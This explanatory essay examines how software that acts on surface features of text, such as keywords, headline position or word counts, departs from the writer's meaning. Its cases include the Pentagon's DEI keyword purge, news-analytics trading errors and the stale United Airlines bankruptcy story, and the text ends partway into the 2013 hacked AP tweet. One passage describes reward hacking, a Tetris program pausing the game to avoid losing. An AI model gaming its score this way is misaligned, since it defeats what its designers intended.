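# When Acting on Text Without Modeling Its Intended Meaning Becomes an Alignment Hazard

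## Surface features and intended meaning

Much software acts on human writing without working out what the writer meant. It relies on surface features, which are properties a program can detect without understanding the text, such as a keyword, length, formatting, or tone. The intended meaning is what the writer wanted readers to understand. Surface features often accompany a particular meaning, and a program that tracks the feature then behaves much as if it understood the meaning. But sometimes the feature appears without the meaning. These cases matter to researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, because developers train current language models partly on automatic scores of text.

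A simple example comes from the US Defense Department in March 2025. In late February, it had ordered the armed services to take down online material promoting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) within about a week. *Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge* (Copp, Baldor and Vineys, 2025) describes a database, obtained by the Associated Press, of more than 26,000 images that the services had marked for removal. The list included the Enola Gay, the B-29 that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, apparently because the file contained the word "gay". It also included photographs of a California dredging project where a local engineer was named Gay, and one of Army biologists recording the weight, size, hatchery and gender of fish.

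The reporters wrote "apparently" because they had inferred the cause from the database, but officials later confirmed it. One official blamed search terms such as "gender" and "gay" for the flagging of the Enola Gay images, according to NHPR's *Pentagon restores webpages of Black veterans, Navajo Code Talkers and others* (2025). Another attributed the removals to search terms in ABC7's *DOD says it 'mistakenly removed' Jackie Robinson, other content from website*. MPR News' *The Pentagon's DEI purge* (2025) gives the fullest account of the mechanism. Software searched military websites for dozens of keywords, without having to establish what any page was about. When it found a keyword, it added "DEI" to the page's web address, which flagged the page and led to its removal.

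### What a sentence means and what a speaker means

In *Meaning*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1957) gave an influential account of what such a program leaves out. He separated two uses of the verb "mean". Spots on the skin mean measles, and if the patient doesn't have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor is mistaken. The spots are evidence of a condition, while the rings are someone's attempt to tell people something. On Grice's analysis, a person means something by an utterance when they intend it to produce an effect in an audience, partly through the audience's recognition of that intention. A photograph of a man being too familiar with someone's wife will alarm the husband even if he finds it by accident. A drawing of the same scene will alarm him only if he thinks the person who drew it was informing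 him of something and not just doodling.

A keyword filter treats words as evidence of the kind of page they appear on, without considering what the writer meant by them. It takes the letters "gay" as a sign of a certain kind of page, and for some collections of pages they may be quite a good sign.

Grice also distinguished what a sentence means in general from what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* treats as the basic idea of his theory of meaning. One of his best-known illustrations, from *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975), is a teacher's reference for a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy. The letter says only that the pupil's command of English is excellent and that his attendance at tutorials has been regular. It is damning even though everything in it is favourable, and the reader works this out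 from what it omits. The teacher knows the pupil, knows that the reader wants more than this, and has bothered to write, so he must have something to convey that he would rather not put on paper.

Grice held that a reader needs several things to make such an inference: the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to, the presumption that the writer is cooperating, the context, background knowledge, and the fact that both parties know they share all this. A program that counts favourable words has only a rough version of the first item, so it would score the letter as praise. Philosophers and linguists still dispute parts of the theory. People seldom reason consciously in the way Grice described, and some theorists hold that rules of language produce much of what he attributed to reasoning about speakers. Neither objection gives much support to counting words, because the program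 applies neither those rules nor that reasoning.

### Four questions about a text

A reader who has to act on a text can ask four things about it:

1. What is it about?
2. What do its words mean, taken literally?
3. What did the writer mean by them?
4. Should anyone believe it?

A system can get any one of these wrong while getting others right. The Pentagon's software got the topic wrong. A program that sells a company's shares because its name appears next to "bankruptcy" in the headline "Firm denies bankruptcy rumour" has found the right topic but reversed the literal content. A program can get both of those right and still miss the intended meaning of Grice's reference letter. And a passenger can hear three rings, correctly understand that the conductor means the bus is full, and walk away from a bus with empty seats. More skill with language would not have helped the passenger, but looking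 through the window or knowing how often this conductor miscounts would have.

A false text is easily confused with a misread one. In *Climbing towards NLU*, a paper about what language models can learn, Bender and Koller (2020) warn against confusing what a speaker intends to communicate with the truth about the world, since speakers can be mistaken or deceptive. Better reading can fix a misinterpretation, but a false text calls for checking where it came from and whether anyone can verify that origin, or for finding independent evidence of what it reports.

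*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 language models with equal numbers of people in each of four languages on inferences from "if" sentences. People often infer more from these sentences than they strictly imply. A child who hears "if you tidy your room, you can have an ice cream" will normally understand that an untidy room means no ice cream. Some of the models followed the literal logic perfectly but ignored inferences of this general kind, while others stuck to a single interpretation throughout. The result shows that a model can handle literal meaning well without grasping what is implied, though a model that differs from people on conditionals may still do well with irony or hints.

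### Why learning systems settle on surface features

People chose the Pentagon's keywords, but a machine-learning system finds its own cues, and often they are the wrong ones. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures that kept this arrangement but no better than random guessing on pictures that didn't, because it had learned to tell the shapes apart by position rather than appearance.

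Nothing in the training pictures ruled this out. At least three rules sort them correctly: by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Training corrects a network only when it gives the wrong label, so all three rules look equally good. Which one the network learns depends on which is easiest for it, and that depends on its architecture, the training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the procedure used to reduce that error. The usual loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor that works. A different design can block a particular shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same operations across the whole image, could not have used position.

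Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from it. Let *Y* be the property of interest and *F* the surface feature. Inferring *Y* from *F* relies on P(*Y* | *F*), the share of cases with the feature that also have the property. Training and test data from the same source estimate this share under the same conditions, so a high test score doesn't show whether it will hold under others. In one medical example from their paper, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine this with how common pneumonia was there, but had learned little about pneumonia itself.

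In text, the feature may be a single word. BERT, an early language model from Google, scored above chance on a test of reasoning about arguments, partly by detecting the word "not". Bender and Koller recount that its score fell back to chance when researchers added altered examples that balanced such cue words across the right and wrong answers. BERT is now several generations out of date, so its failure is poor evidence of how often current models do this. But the mechanism is not unique to BERT. Geirhos and colleagues found that larger datasets do not eliminate shortcuts, since a larger set of cow photographs still mostly shows cows on grass.

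### Whether form alone can yield meaning

Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language (its marks and sounds) cannot learn meaning, even in principle. They define meaning as a relation *M*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) that match an expression *e* with a communicative intent *i* that the expression can be used to evoke. Text by itself contains only the expressions. To understand is to recover *i* from *e*. A listener first reconstructs the conventional meaning of the words, then uses knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind to arrive at the intent.

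In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict how one of them replies to the other, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well. When the remaining islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", and she may accept this because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has nothing useful to offer because it has never connected the word "stick" with any object.

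Bender and Koller exempt systems that receive something beyond form, such as labels stating how two sentences are related, photographs paired with text, or software tests that pair a program's inputs with its outputs. Many of today's leading models have trained on images, human ratings and the results of running code, so the strict version of the argument does not apply to them.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that the octopus test wrongly assumes that a word's meaning depends on its reference, the thing in the world that it picks out. "Justice" has no discernible referent, and "perpetual motion machine" cannot have one. Even "postage stamp" is hard to tie to its referents, since people would recognise a stamp made of clear glass, or one that existed only online, without ever having considered such a thing. They know the stamp's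 role, which is to be bought and attached to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, meaning lies largely in how concepts relate to one another. Text carries traces of those relations because human thought produced it, much as the moon's motion carries information about gravity. Finding out whether a given model has learned the relations requires examining its internal states, not just its training data.

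This answer seems good on concepts but weaker on intent. Piantadosi and Hill do not claim that models fully capture human meaning, and they list knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's use of words among the things missing. That knowledge is very close to what Grice's reader needs to decode the reference letter. When they discuss communicative intent directly, they mostly defend the idea that a model's own sentences express something, which is different from working out what somebody else meant. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a different reply from Mandelkern and Linzen, who propose that models inherit reference from the community whose writing they learn from, just as people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him. It also cites a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split about evenly on whether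 a model trained on text alone could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

Someone deciding whether to rely on a system doesn't have to settle whether it understands meaning, because a system can grasp a meaning without acting on it. People can do the same, as happened at the Pentagon. Software did not work well on social media sites, so service members and civilians went through those posts by hand. They could all read English, but according to MPR News they were often confused about what to remove once a keyword had turned up, and they erred on the side of removal. Officials saw incomplete compliance as dangerous, since a senior leader could lose his or her job over a stray post. Similarly, a language model that could explain why the Enola Gay has nothing to do with diversity policy might still delete the photograph if its training had favoured deletion whenever the word "gay" appeared.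 Conversely, a crude filter with no understanding can work well enough where the word is a reliable sign of the meaning. A useful test is to change the surface feature while holding the meaning fixed, or the reverse, and see which of them the system's behaviour follows.

### When a shortcut becomes an alignment hazard

All of these systems make errors, but most errors are no cause for alarm. If a spam filter hides a wedding invitation, the guest can find it in the junk folder and someone can adjust the filter. An alignment hazard is a condition in which a system reliably pursues something other than what its designers or users meant, with harm that ordinary correction does not catch in time. "Pursues" does not imply that the system wants anything. A keyword filter pursues keywords because it keeps selecting them whatever the pages are about. Both parts of the definition must hold. Random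 mistakes fail the first part because they do not push in any direction, and a systematic mistake that somebody notices and reverses the same afternoon fails the second.

The Pentagon case clearly meets the first part for the Enola Gay, since the department called that removal a mistake. It is less clear for other pages. Some officials understood the order to cover stories about the first women in various combat roles, while others were still waiting for guidance on whether such "firsts" counted as history. If the people giving an instruction have not decided what they mean by it, nobody can measure how far the system has departed from their meaning.

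Whether relying on a surface feature becomes a hazard plausibly depends on four conditions. One is whether the correlation between feature and meaning is stable. The keyword "gay" might do tolerably well on a set of recent press releases about personnel policy, but it does badly on an archive that goes back to 1945 and includes aircraft, engineers and fish surveys, because the mix of documents is different.

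Surface features can also become less reliable when people adapt to the system that uses them. No one chose the name Enola Gay with a filter in mind, since the plane was named decades before the search. But some investors use news analytics, software that scores articles for tone and for which companies they concern, and a company that knows this has a reason to choose its words for the software. Reliance on the correlation can then break it, making past accuracy a poor guide to future accuracy.

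A third consideration is how strongly something optimizes the system's score. The Pentagon ran its keywords over pages that already existed, so the damage was limited to the pages that happened to match. A reward model, by contrast, scores text so that developers can train another model to produce text that scores well. That training amounts to a long search for whatever raises the score, including things the designers never thought of, so it finds the places where the score and the intention differ even without an adversary. Geirhos and colleagues place this problem, which researchers call reward hacking, in the same family as shortcut learning, and mention a program that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game.

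The remaining condition is whether people catch mistakes and can reverse them, and the Pentagon's record on this is mixed. On March 7, the day of the AP report, a Defense Department account dismissed the story about the Enola Gay as "fake news". About two weeks later, the department's chief spokesman acknowledged that "AI tools and other software" had led to the removal of important content by mistake. The errors had been found largely through press attention and complaints from tribes, lawmakers and veterans. The department restored several well-known pages within days of the complaints, but no one complained about other pages. Each unit had been responsible for preserving its own images, and often did so by taking screenshots. An official told Copp and colleagues that it would be difficult to restore anything from these. Officials warned that many of the posts might be permanently lost.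 On March 22, at least two images of the Enola Gay were still missing.

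## How news-reading programs turn headlines into trades

Traders who want to act on news within a second don't have time to read it, so news analytics firms sell them numerical scores. RavenPack, a major provider, runs every story on the Dow Jones Newswire through a program that identifies which companies it concerns, and rates how closely it concerns them and whether it is good or bad news for them. Hedge funds and other customers feed these scores into their own programs, which can place orders without anyone looking at the story. The scores arrived about 300 milliseconds after the story, according to *First to “Read” the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015).

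### From a press release to an order

In one of their examples, the software company SPS Commerce put out a press release on the morning of May 23, 2012, headed "SPS Commerce Named SuiteCloud Developer Network Partner of the Year by NetSuite". The award from NetSuite, another software company, was mildly good news for SPS and hardly news at all for NetSuite shareholders.

The software first finds the companies mentioned in a story. According to RavenPack's user guide (2016), it identifies them by their full and short names, abbreviations, stock identifiers and subsidiaries as they stood on the day of the story. It makes a separate record for each company mentioned, but none for a company that the text doesn't mention, however much the news might affect it.

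Each record then gets a relevance score from 0 to 100. If the program recognises the event, such as an acquisition or a share buyback, and the company has an important part in it, the score is 100. If it doesn't recognise the event, it bases the score on where the company's name first appears, how often it appears and how many other names the story contains. In that case, a name in the headline scores at least 90. A company in a minor role, such as a bank advising on an acquisition, typically scores about 20.

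RavenPack advised customers to keep only scores of 90 and above, but customers can choose their own threshold. *Machine Learning Panel Data Regressions with Heavy-tailed Dependent Data* (2020) keeps scores of 75 and above, while *Twitter Sentiment Analysis Applied to Finance* (2015) keeps only scores of 100.

The program did not recognise the event in the SPS release, but NetSuite's name was in the headline, and NetSuite scored 96. A name's position is a surface feature that is usually useful, because headline writers tend to name the company a story is about, but this headline also named NetSuite as the company handing out the prize.

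The program then scores tone, also from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. When it recognises the event in a story, it draws on surveys in which financial experts rated how good or bad each type of event is for a company. It adjusts the score for figures in the text, such as how far earnings beat expectations. For other stories, it combines several methods, including a search for emotionally charged words. Many stories need this second kind of score, because the program identified the event in only 35% of the relevant records from 2009 to 2012 that von Beschwitz and colleagues examined. RavenPack officials later called a plain positive-negative split overly simplistic, according to WatersTechnology's *RavenPack Revamps Sentiment Analysis, Focuses on Unstructured Data Beyond Twitter Analytics*. The program scored the SPS release as positive, which was fair for SPS but almost meaningless for NetSuite.

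The program also checks whether the story is new, since prices may already reflect an old one. Mizuno, Ohnishi and Watanabe (2015), in *Novel and topical business news and their impact on stock market activities*, compared over 90 million business articles with US share prices from 2003 to 2014. Prices and trading volumes responded significantly to articles that had no similar predecessor and that many news agencies reported at once. RavenPack gives the first story about an event a novelty score of 100, the next one within 24 hours 75, then 56, 42 and so on. The count restarts after a gap of more than 24 hours, so a repeat of old news can score 100. Customers can screen out such repeats using a separate field that gives the number of days since the last similar story.

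RavenPack's part ends there, and the customer's program decides whether to trade. One simple rule the guide offers as a possibility is to buy if the combined tone score is above 50, sell short (sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less) if it is below 50, and otherwise do nothing. A customer who applied this rule with the recommended relevance filter would have bought NetSuite. The share price reacted at once and partly reversed after about 30 seconds, all within a 25-cent range on a price of about $45. When RavenPack later ran a newer version of its software on the same release, NetSuite's relevance score was 20.

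The basic design is common and has lasted. Thomson Reuters (2015) sold a rival product that scored stories for tone, relevance and novelty across 35,000 companies. *Track or Follow?* (2026) describes a trading system of several AI agents that also drops any story scoring below 0.5 on relevance or novelty.

### Scoring tone with a word list

The simplest way to score tone is to count words. Someone draws up a list of negative words, and the program divides the number of times they occur by the length of the text. Researchers call this a "bag of words" method because it records how often each word appears but ignores word order. RavenPack's scores involve a good deal more than word counts, but much of the research on financial text has relied on this method.

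The invented sentence "The board thanked its vice president for record profits after tax at the foreign mine" has 15 words. Five of them (board, vice, tax, foreign and mine) are on the negative list of the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary, a general word list from psychology and sociology. The sentence therefore scores as one-third negative, although it reports good news.

Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, measured how often the Harvard list, a general word list, mislabels words as negative in 10-Ks, the annual reports that US companies file with regulators. In 50,115 reports from 1994 to 2008, 73.8% of the occurrences of words the list calls negative were of words that are not typically negative in finance. Because the figure counts occurrences rather than dictionary entries, a few very common words can account for much of it. CFA Institute's *The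 Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis* (2015) summarises research on another general list with the same fault, from the software package Diction, which classes "vice" and "gross" as pessimistic.

Almost every company writes about tax, so counting "tax" as negative mostly adds noise. Counting "mine", "cancer" or "crude" as negative is worse because these words identify an industry. A company that makes cancer drugs would score as negative year after year, and a researcher might mistake its line of business for a sign of poor prospects. Legal boilerplate can mislead in a similar way. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, most annual reports included a standard certificate from the chief executive that contains words such as "untrue", "weaknesses" and "fraud". Loughran and McDonald left such exhibits out of their main counts.

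They also compiled a list of 2,337 words that are usually negative in finance, including "felony", "litigation" and "misstatement". The invented sentence contains no words from this list. They then sorted companies into five groups by the proportion of negative words in their reports and compared the groups' stock returns, relative to the market, from the filing date to three days after it. The Harvard list produced no discernible pattern, but the finance list produced a strong one: companies with more negative reports tended to have lower returns. Neither list predicted returns over a longer period well enough to support a trading strategy.

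A specialised list still ignores context. "The court threw out the litigation" contains the negative word "litigation" but is good news for the defendant. Negation makes positive words less reliable than negative ones, because companies often report bad news by negating a positive word ("did not benefit") but seldom report good news by negating a negative one ("not downgraded"). Loughran and McDonald think this probably explains why earlier researchers found little use for lists of positive words.

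A better list turned out not to be the only remedy. Loughran and McDonald also tried giving each word a weight *w* in each report:

*w* = [(1 + log *tf*) / (1 + log *a*)] × log(*N* / *df*)

Here *tf* is the number of times the word appears in the report, *a* is the average word count in that report, *N* is the number of reports and *df* is the number of reports containing the word. The first factor keeps a word that appears a hundred times from counting a hundred times as much as a word that appears once. The second reduces the weight of words that appear in most reports. "Loss" appears in more than 90% of the reports, so its second factor is at most about 0.1. "Aggravates" appears ten times in the whole collection, and its second factor is above 8. With this weighting, the Harvard list and the finance list generally gave similar results. Much of the trouble with the Harvard list evidently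 came from a few very common words, and the formula reduced that trouble without using any information about what the words mean.

Even the unweighted Harvard list has some value. Loughran and McDonald describe a 2007 study by the economist Paul Tetlock, who found that high levels of pessimistic words in a *Wall Street Journal* market column preceded lower share returns the next day.

### What happened when the scores were wrong

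When a share price jumps after a story that RavenPack scored as good news, the news itself may be the reason. To isolate the effect of the score, von Beschwitz and colleagues needed stories that RavenPack had scored wrongly, which they identified by comparing versions of its service. The real-time service began in April 2009, with a second version in mid-2011 and a third in September 2012, and RavenPack ran each version over old stories going back to February 2004. The researchers treated the newest version's relevance scores as correct and the older versions' scores as what traders had seen at the time.

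This gave them three main groups of records, which have unwieldy abbreviations in the paper and plainer names here:

- Hits scored 90 or above in both the old and the new software. There were 314,570 of these while the service was live.
- Misses scored 90 or above in the new software, but the old software had scored them lower or had not linked them to the company at all. There were 7,342.
- False alarms scored 90 or above in the old software only. The NetSuite record is one.

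Hits and misses were about equally important to the companies, but only the hits had been sent to customers as relevant. If programs were trading on the scores, prices should have moved sooner after hits than after misses. The researchers added the size of the price change in the first five seconds to the size of the change over the rest of the first two minutes, then calculated what share of the total came in the first five seconds. A person can read a story and trade on it within two minutes, but not within five seconds.

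On average, 13.2% of the price movement came in the first five seconds. The share was 1.3 percentage points, or about a tenth, higher for hits than for misses. For hits, trading volume also arrived earlier, and the early price changes followed RavenPack's tone score more closely. Trading also became more expensive in those first seconds. The researchers attribute this to other traders offering worse prices when they suspect the person on the other side has faster information.

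The gap between hits and misses appeared when the service went live in April 2009, which is good evidence that the scores themselves sped up trading, rather than hits being clearer or more important stories. Nobody could trade on the scores before then, so the researchers used the older records as a placebo test. In the five years before launch, the same comparison gave a difference in speed of about −0.01 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hits and misses also moved prices by nearly the same amount over two minutes. The result held when the researchers left out the financial crisis, and again when they left out the years before a 2007 change in US trading rules.

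False alarms were harder to study. The natural comparison was with stories that both versions had rated low, but false alarms had moved prices more than those stories even before launch, so they evidently had some relevance, though less than their scores implied. The researchers instead compared false alarms after launch with false alarms from before it. After launch, prices moved about half a basis point (0.005%) further in the direction of the tone score during the first five seconds, or a quarter of a cent on a $50 share.

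In the paper's graph, the price reaction to false alarms at first looks much like the reaction to hits. It begins to reverse after about 30 seconds, and most of it is gone after two minutes. The evidence for the reversal is weaker than for the initial push. The two were estimated to be about the same size, but the reversal was not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to the small number of false alarms. They infer from the timing that human traders who had by then read the story corrected the price, but the data do not identify who traded. CAIA's *Inaccurate News Analytics*, a commentary from an association of investment professionals, points out that 30 seconds is also plenty of time for a better program to profit from the mistake.

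The researchers described the result more calmly in later versions of the paper. In 2015 they compared the false alarms to miniature flash crashes (sudden price falls that quickly reverse) and warned that they might reduce market stability. Both later versions (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2018, 2020) report "small price distortions that are corrected quickly", which better fits an effect of half a basis point. The 2018 text still gave the 30-second figure and, as quoted by CAIA, called the market "quite resilient" against such errors.

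Customers also seem to have noticed how accurate the scores were. In the 2015 draft, the extra five-second reaction was larger in industries where RavenPack's tone scores had predicted prices well over the previous six months. A one-standard-deviation improvement in that record raised the extra reaction by 57% to 100%.

On this evidence, an ordinary misreading of a newswire story is not an alignment hazard. The old software systematically favoured companies with their names in headlines, but the average harm was tiny and did not last. Anyone who spotted the error could make money by trading against it. No such incentive existed when the Pentagon's software flagged the Enola Gay. But the study covers only RavenPack, while other firms sell similar scores and some traders process news themselves. An average over thousands of minor errors is also a poor guide to the harm from a rare large one,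 or from a message that is false to begin with, such as the April 2013 tweet reporting explosions at the White House.

### Reading past the spin in press releases

The software affected the market most through press releases, which companies write about themselves and which are seldom neutral. In *Information or Spin?*, Ma (2013) examined major events that US companies had to report in an official notice. Companies also chose to issue a press release in 37% of cases, and were more likely to when the notice was positive in tone. The releases differed in tone from the notices, partly because they quoted company officers.

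In the 2020 version of their paper, von Beschwitz and colleagues credit news analytics with "a particular skill" in seeing through the positive spin of press releases. In 2018, they had instead attributed the large effect to press releases being timelier and easier for a program to interpret.

A program could correct for spin without working out what the writer intended. It could identify the reported event and score that, so the adjectives around it would matter little. It could also learn how much press releases usually exaggerate and lower all their scores accordingly. Either method might beat a hurried person who takes the chief executive's quote at face value. The second would stop working, though, if companies adapted their wording to the software.

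A program that shows skill on average may still misread individual releases. In April 2009, the bank Associated Banc-Corp announced quarterly earnings of $0.28 per share, up from $0.11 the quarter before. Further down in the release, the bank said it was cutting its dividend to five cents to preserve capital and had set aside $105.4 million for loan losses. The old and new versions of RavenPack both scored the release as positive, though a person might have hesitated to do so.

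### Hathaway, O'Reilly and other mistaken names

The best-known stories about programs misreading the news have much weaker evidence behind them. *Berkshire Anne Hathaway*, a 2011 post on the blog kottke.org, repeats the claim that shares of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, seem to rise when the actress Anne Hathaway is in the news. It quotes the explanation that trading firms look for correlations between everything and everything else, and their computers might have found this one without anyone putting it into words.

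*How Bill O’Reilly Leaving Fox Fired Up O’Reilly Auto Parts Stock* (Wieczner, 2017) gives a different version of the story, in which an early program that searched Twitter mistook a flurry of posts about Anne Hathaway for posts about Berkshire Hathaway and bought the shares. That would be a mistake about who the text concerned. The program in the blog's version makes no such mistake, because it trades on a pattern in numbers and has no representation of either Hathaway.

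Neither account names a fund or gives a price, a date or a record of a trade. To test the claim, someone would have to choose the days of heavy Hathaway coverage before looking at the share price, exclude days with news about Berkshire itself, and compare Berkshire's returns on the remaining days with the market's. Berkshire usually publishes its annual results and Buffett's letter in late February, close to the Academy Awards, when film stars get more attention. A few coincidences between Hathaway coverage and share price moves at that time of year would therefore be very weak evidence.

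On a Wednesday in April 2017, as reports spread that the television host Bill O'Reilly was about to leave Fox News, shares of the unrelated retailer O'Reilly Automotive rose by as much as 3%. They closed up 1.1% on a day when the market fell and no other company news seemed to explain the rise. Some investors blamed programs that trade on social media posts for confusing the two. Joe Gits, who ran a firm that produces scores from such posts, told Wieczner that some programs probably made this mistake but that his own firm's scores were unaffected. He also suggested another explanation, that investors may have decided auto parts retailers had lost less business to Amazon than feared.

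Comparing the stock with other auto parts retailers that day would help separate these explanations, since relief about Amazon should have lifted them too. Records of who bought the shares, and whether they bought after bursts of posts, would help more. Wieczner's account includes neither. Another reason for doubt is that the 1.1% gain was about 200 times the average price effect that von Beschwitz and colleagues found for a false alarm, and it lasted until the market closed. But a day of trending posts is a much bigger stimulus than one press release, so their result doesn't rule the story out.

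People make the same kind of mistake without software. In the 2001 paper *Massively Confused Investors Making Conspicuously Ignorant Choices*, Michael Rashes studied two securities with similar ticker symbols. MCI Communications, a telephone company, traded as MCIC, while the symbol MCI belonged to Massmutual Corporate Investors, an unrelated investment fund. Their returns and trading volumes moved together over short periods, apparently because some people who meant to trade the telephone company traded the fund instead. The resulting price errors tended to last several days. This happened in the 1990s, long before RavenPack sold real-time scores.

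## Market shocks from stale, misquoted and false messages

The misreadings in RavenPack's records typically moved a share price by a few thousandths of a percent, and the pricing error began to fade after about 30 seconds. Four better-known episodes moved prices much more. In 2008, shares in the parent company of United Airlines lost three-quarters of their value within minutes after a six-year-old article resurfaced. In 2013, a false tweet briefly lowered the US stock market by about 1%, and in 2025 a false headline set off a $2.4 trillion market swing. In 2026, US crude oil fell by as much as 19% on a day when the energy secretary's account posted a false statement.

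It is tempting to treat all four as cases of computers misreading the news. But the messages of 2013 and 2026 meant what they said and were false, so even a perfect reader could have believed them. Misreading played a part only in 2008 and probably in 2025, and people did at least some of it. (All times below are US Eastern.)

### United Airlines, September 8, 2008

On December 10, 2002, the *Chicago Tribune* published an article about the bankruptcy of United's parent company, UAL. The article stayed in an online database shared by the publisher's newspapers, including the *Sun-Sentinel* in Florida. domain-b's *Tribune blames Google for confusion over old UA report* (2008) quotes a timeline released by the publisher, which shows a single visit to the article at 1:00:34 am on Sunday, September 7, 2008. So few people were reading the business pages at that hour that this one visit apparently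 put the article on the list of most-viewed stories.

According to Google's account, *Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008), its crawler, the program that looks for new web pages, checked the *Sun-Sentinel* site at 1:17 am and again at 1:36, when it found and followed a link that had not been there before. The article page carried the date September 7, 2008, so Google News indexed the story as new. The publisher replied that the same crawler had visited the article on September 2 and 3 and had apparently treated it as old news.

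On Monday morning a reporter for a newsletter about the bonds of troubled companies ran a routine web search for "bankruptcy 2008", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*. The United story came up, and the reporter sent a summary to the Bloomberg Professional service, which many traders use. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, pieced together what followed from press reports:

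| Time | Event | UAL share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 | The reporter sends the summary to Bloomberg's service | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | The price begins to fall sharply | |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its low | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | Bloomberg News runs a headline citing the article | |
| 11:07 | The Nasdaq exchange halts trading in the shares | about $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | (halted) |
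| 11:29 | Bloomberg explains that the story dates from 2002 | (halted) |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | about $11.25 |
| 4:00 | The market closes | $10.92 |

The mistake here was about the article's literal content, one of the four things a reader can ask about a text. Everyone had the right company, and the article was true when the *Tribune* published it. But "UAL files for bankruptcy" refers to a different event depending on its date, which both the crawler and the reporter got wrong.

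The article apparently contained no date, but it gave United's share price as 97 cents, when the shares had opened that morning at about $12. The readers' comments below it dated from 2002. In a statement quoted by Out-Law, a legal news service, the publisher complained that nobody who passed the story along seemed to have read it. David Schaper reported for NPR that the research firm insisted the story on Google had carried the date September 8, 2008, with nothing to show that it was old. Even so, a person who knew anything about United and read as far as the share price would have questioned the story.

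The shares hit their low three minutes before the Bloomberg News headline appeared, so the early sellers must have been reacting to something else, presumably the reporter's summary. The price had regained more than half its loss by the time Nasdaq halted trading, nine minutes before Bloomberg reported the denial. Some buyers evidently doubted the story, or thought the shares were worth more than $3 even if it was true.

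### How long the damage lasted

By the time trading resumed, anyone who followed the news could know that United had not filed for bankruptcy again. Yet the shares ended the day 11.2% below Friday's close. Some of that might have happened anyway, so Carvalho and colleagues estimated where the price would have gone without the false story. They used this model:

*r*<sub>UA</sub> − *r* = *c* + *β*<sub>M</sub>(*r*<sub>M</sub> − *r*) + *β*<sub>A</sub>(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*) + *β*<sub>O</sub>(*r*<sub>O</sub> − *r*) + *e*

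The left side is the return on United's shares above the risk-free interest rate *r*. The right side includes the corresponding returns for the stock market (M), a world airline index (A) and crude oil (O). Each *β* measures how strongly United's shares usually moved with that factor, *c* is a constant, and *e* is the part of the return that the three factors don't explain. The researchers fitted the model to price movements over 15-minute intervals from March 3 to September 5, 2008, and it explained about 40% of the variation in that period. They then used the actual returns for the market, the airline index and oil after September 8 to predict United's share price, and compared the prediction with the real price.

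The actual price stayed more than two standard errors below the prediction for three trading sessions, and from September 9 to 12 it averaged 19% below it. The price returned to within one standard error in the sixth session and matched the prediction in the seventh. From September 16 to 24 the average gap was 0.3%.

Nobody knows why the recovery took so long. The shock might have scared off traders and made the shares harder to trade, but in the following days trading volume was not low and the gap between buying and selling prices was ordinary. Investors might have come to distrust information about United and wanted a discount for it, but that should have made the share price more volatile than usual, and after the first day it wasn't. A third possible explanation was United's dependence on JPMorgan Chase in the week before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, but adding bank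 shares to the model hardly changed the result. A later summary, *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2011), left the question unanswered.

One company in one turbulent week is weak evidence for how long the effects of false news usually last. The model's estimate also includes the effect of anything else specific to United that week. But four other US airlines followed a similar pattern. Their shares fell by 26% to 32% at worst on September 8, closed 2.5% to 5.3% down, and took about a week to return to the levels that similar models predicted. At the lowest prices, the accidental report of United's bankruptcy had cut the five companies' combined market value by about $3.5 billion.

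Two earlier hoaxes support the same conclusion. In August 2000, a fake press release about the accounts of Emulex, a technology company, cut its share price by more than 58% before trading halted. In April 1999, a web page made to look like Bloomberg News announced a takeover of PairGain Technologies, whose shares rose more than 30%. Both hoaxes were reportedly exposed before the market closed, but Emulex still ended the day down 6.5% and PairGain up 10.3%.

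### The hacked AP account, April 23, 2013

At 1:07:50 pm on April 23, 2013, hackers posted from the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Twitter users shared the message about 4,000 times in less than a minute, according to *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014).

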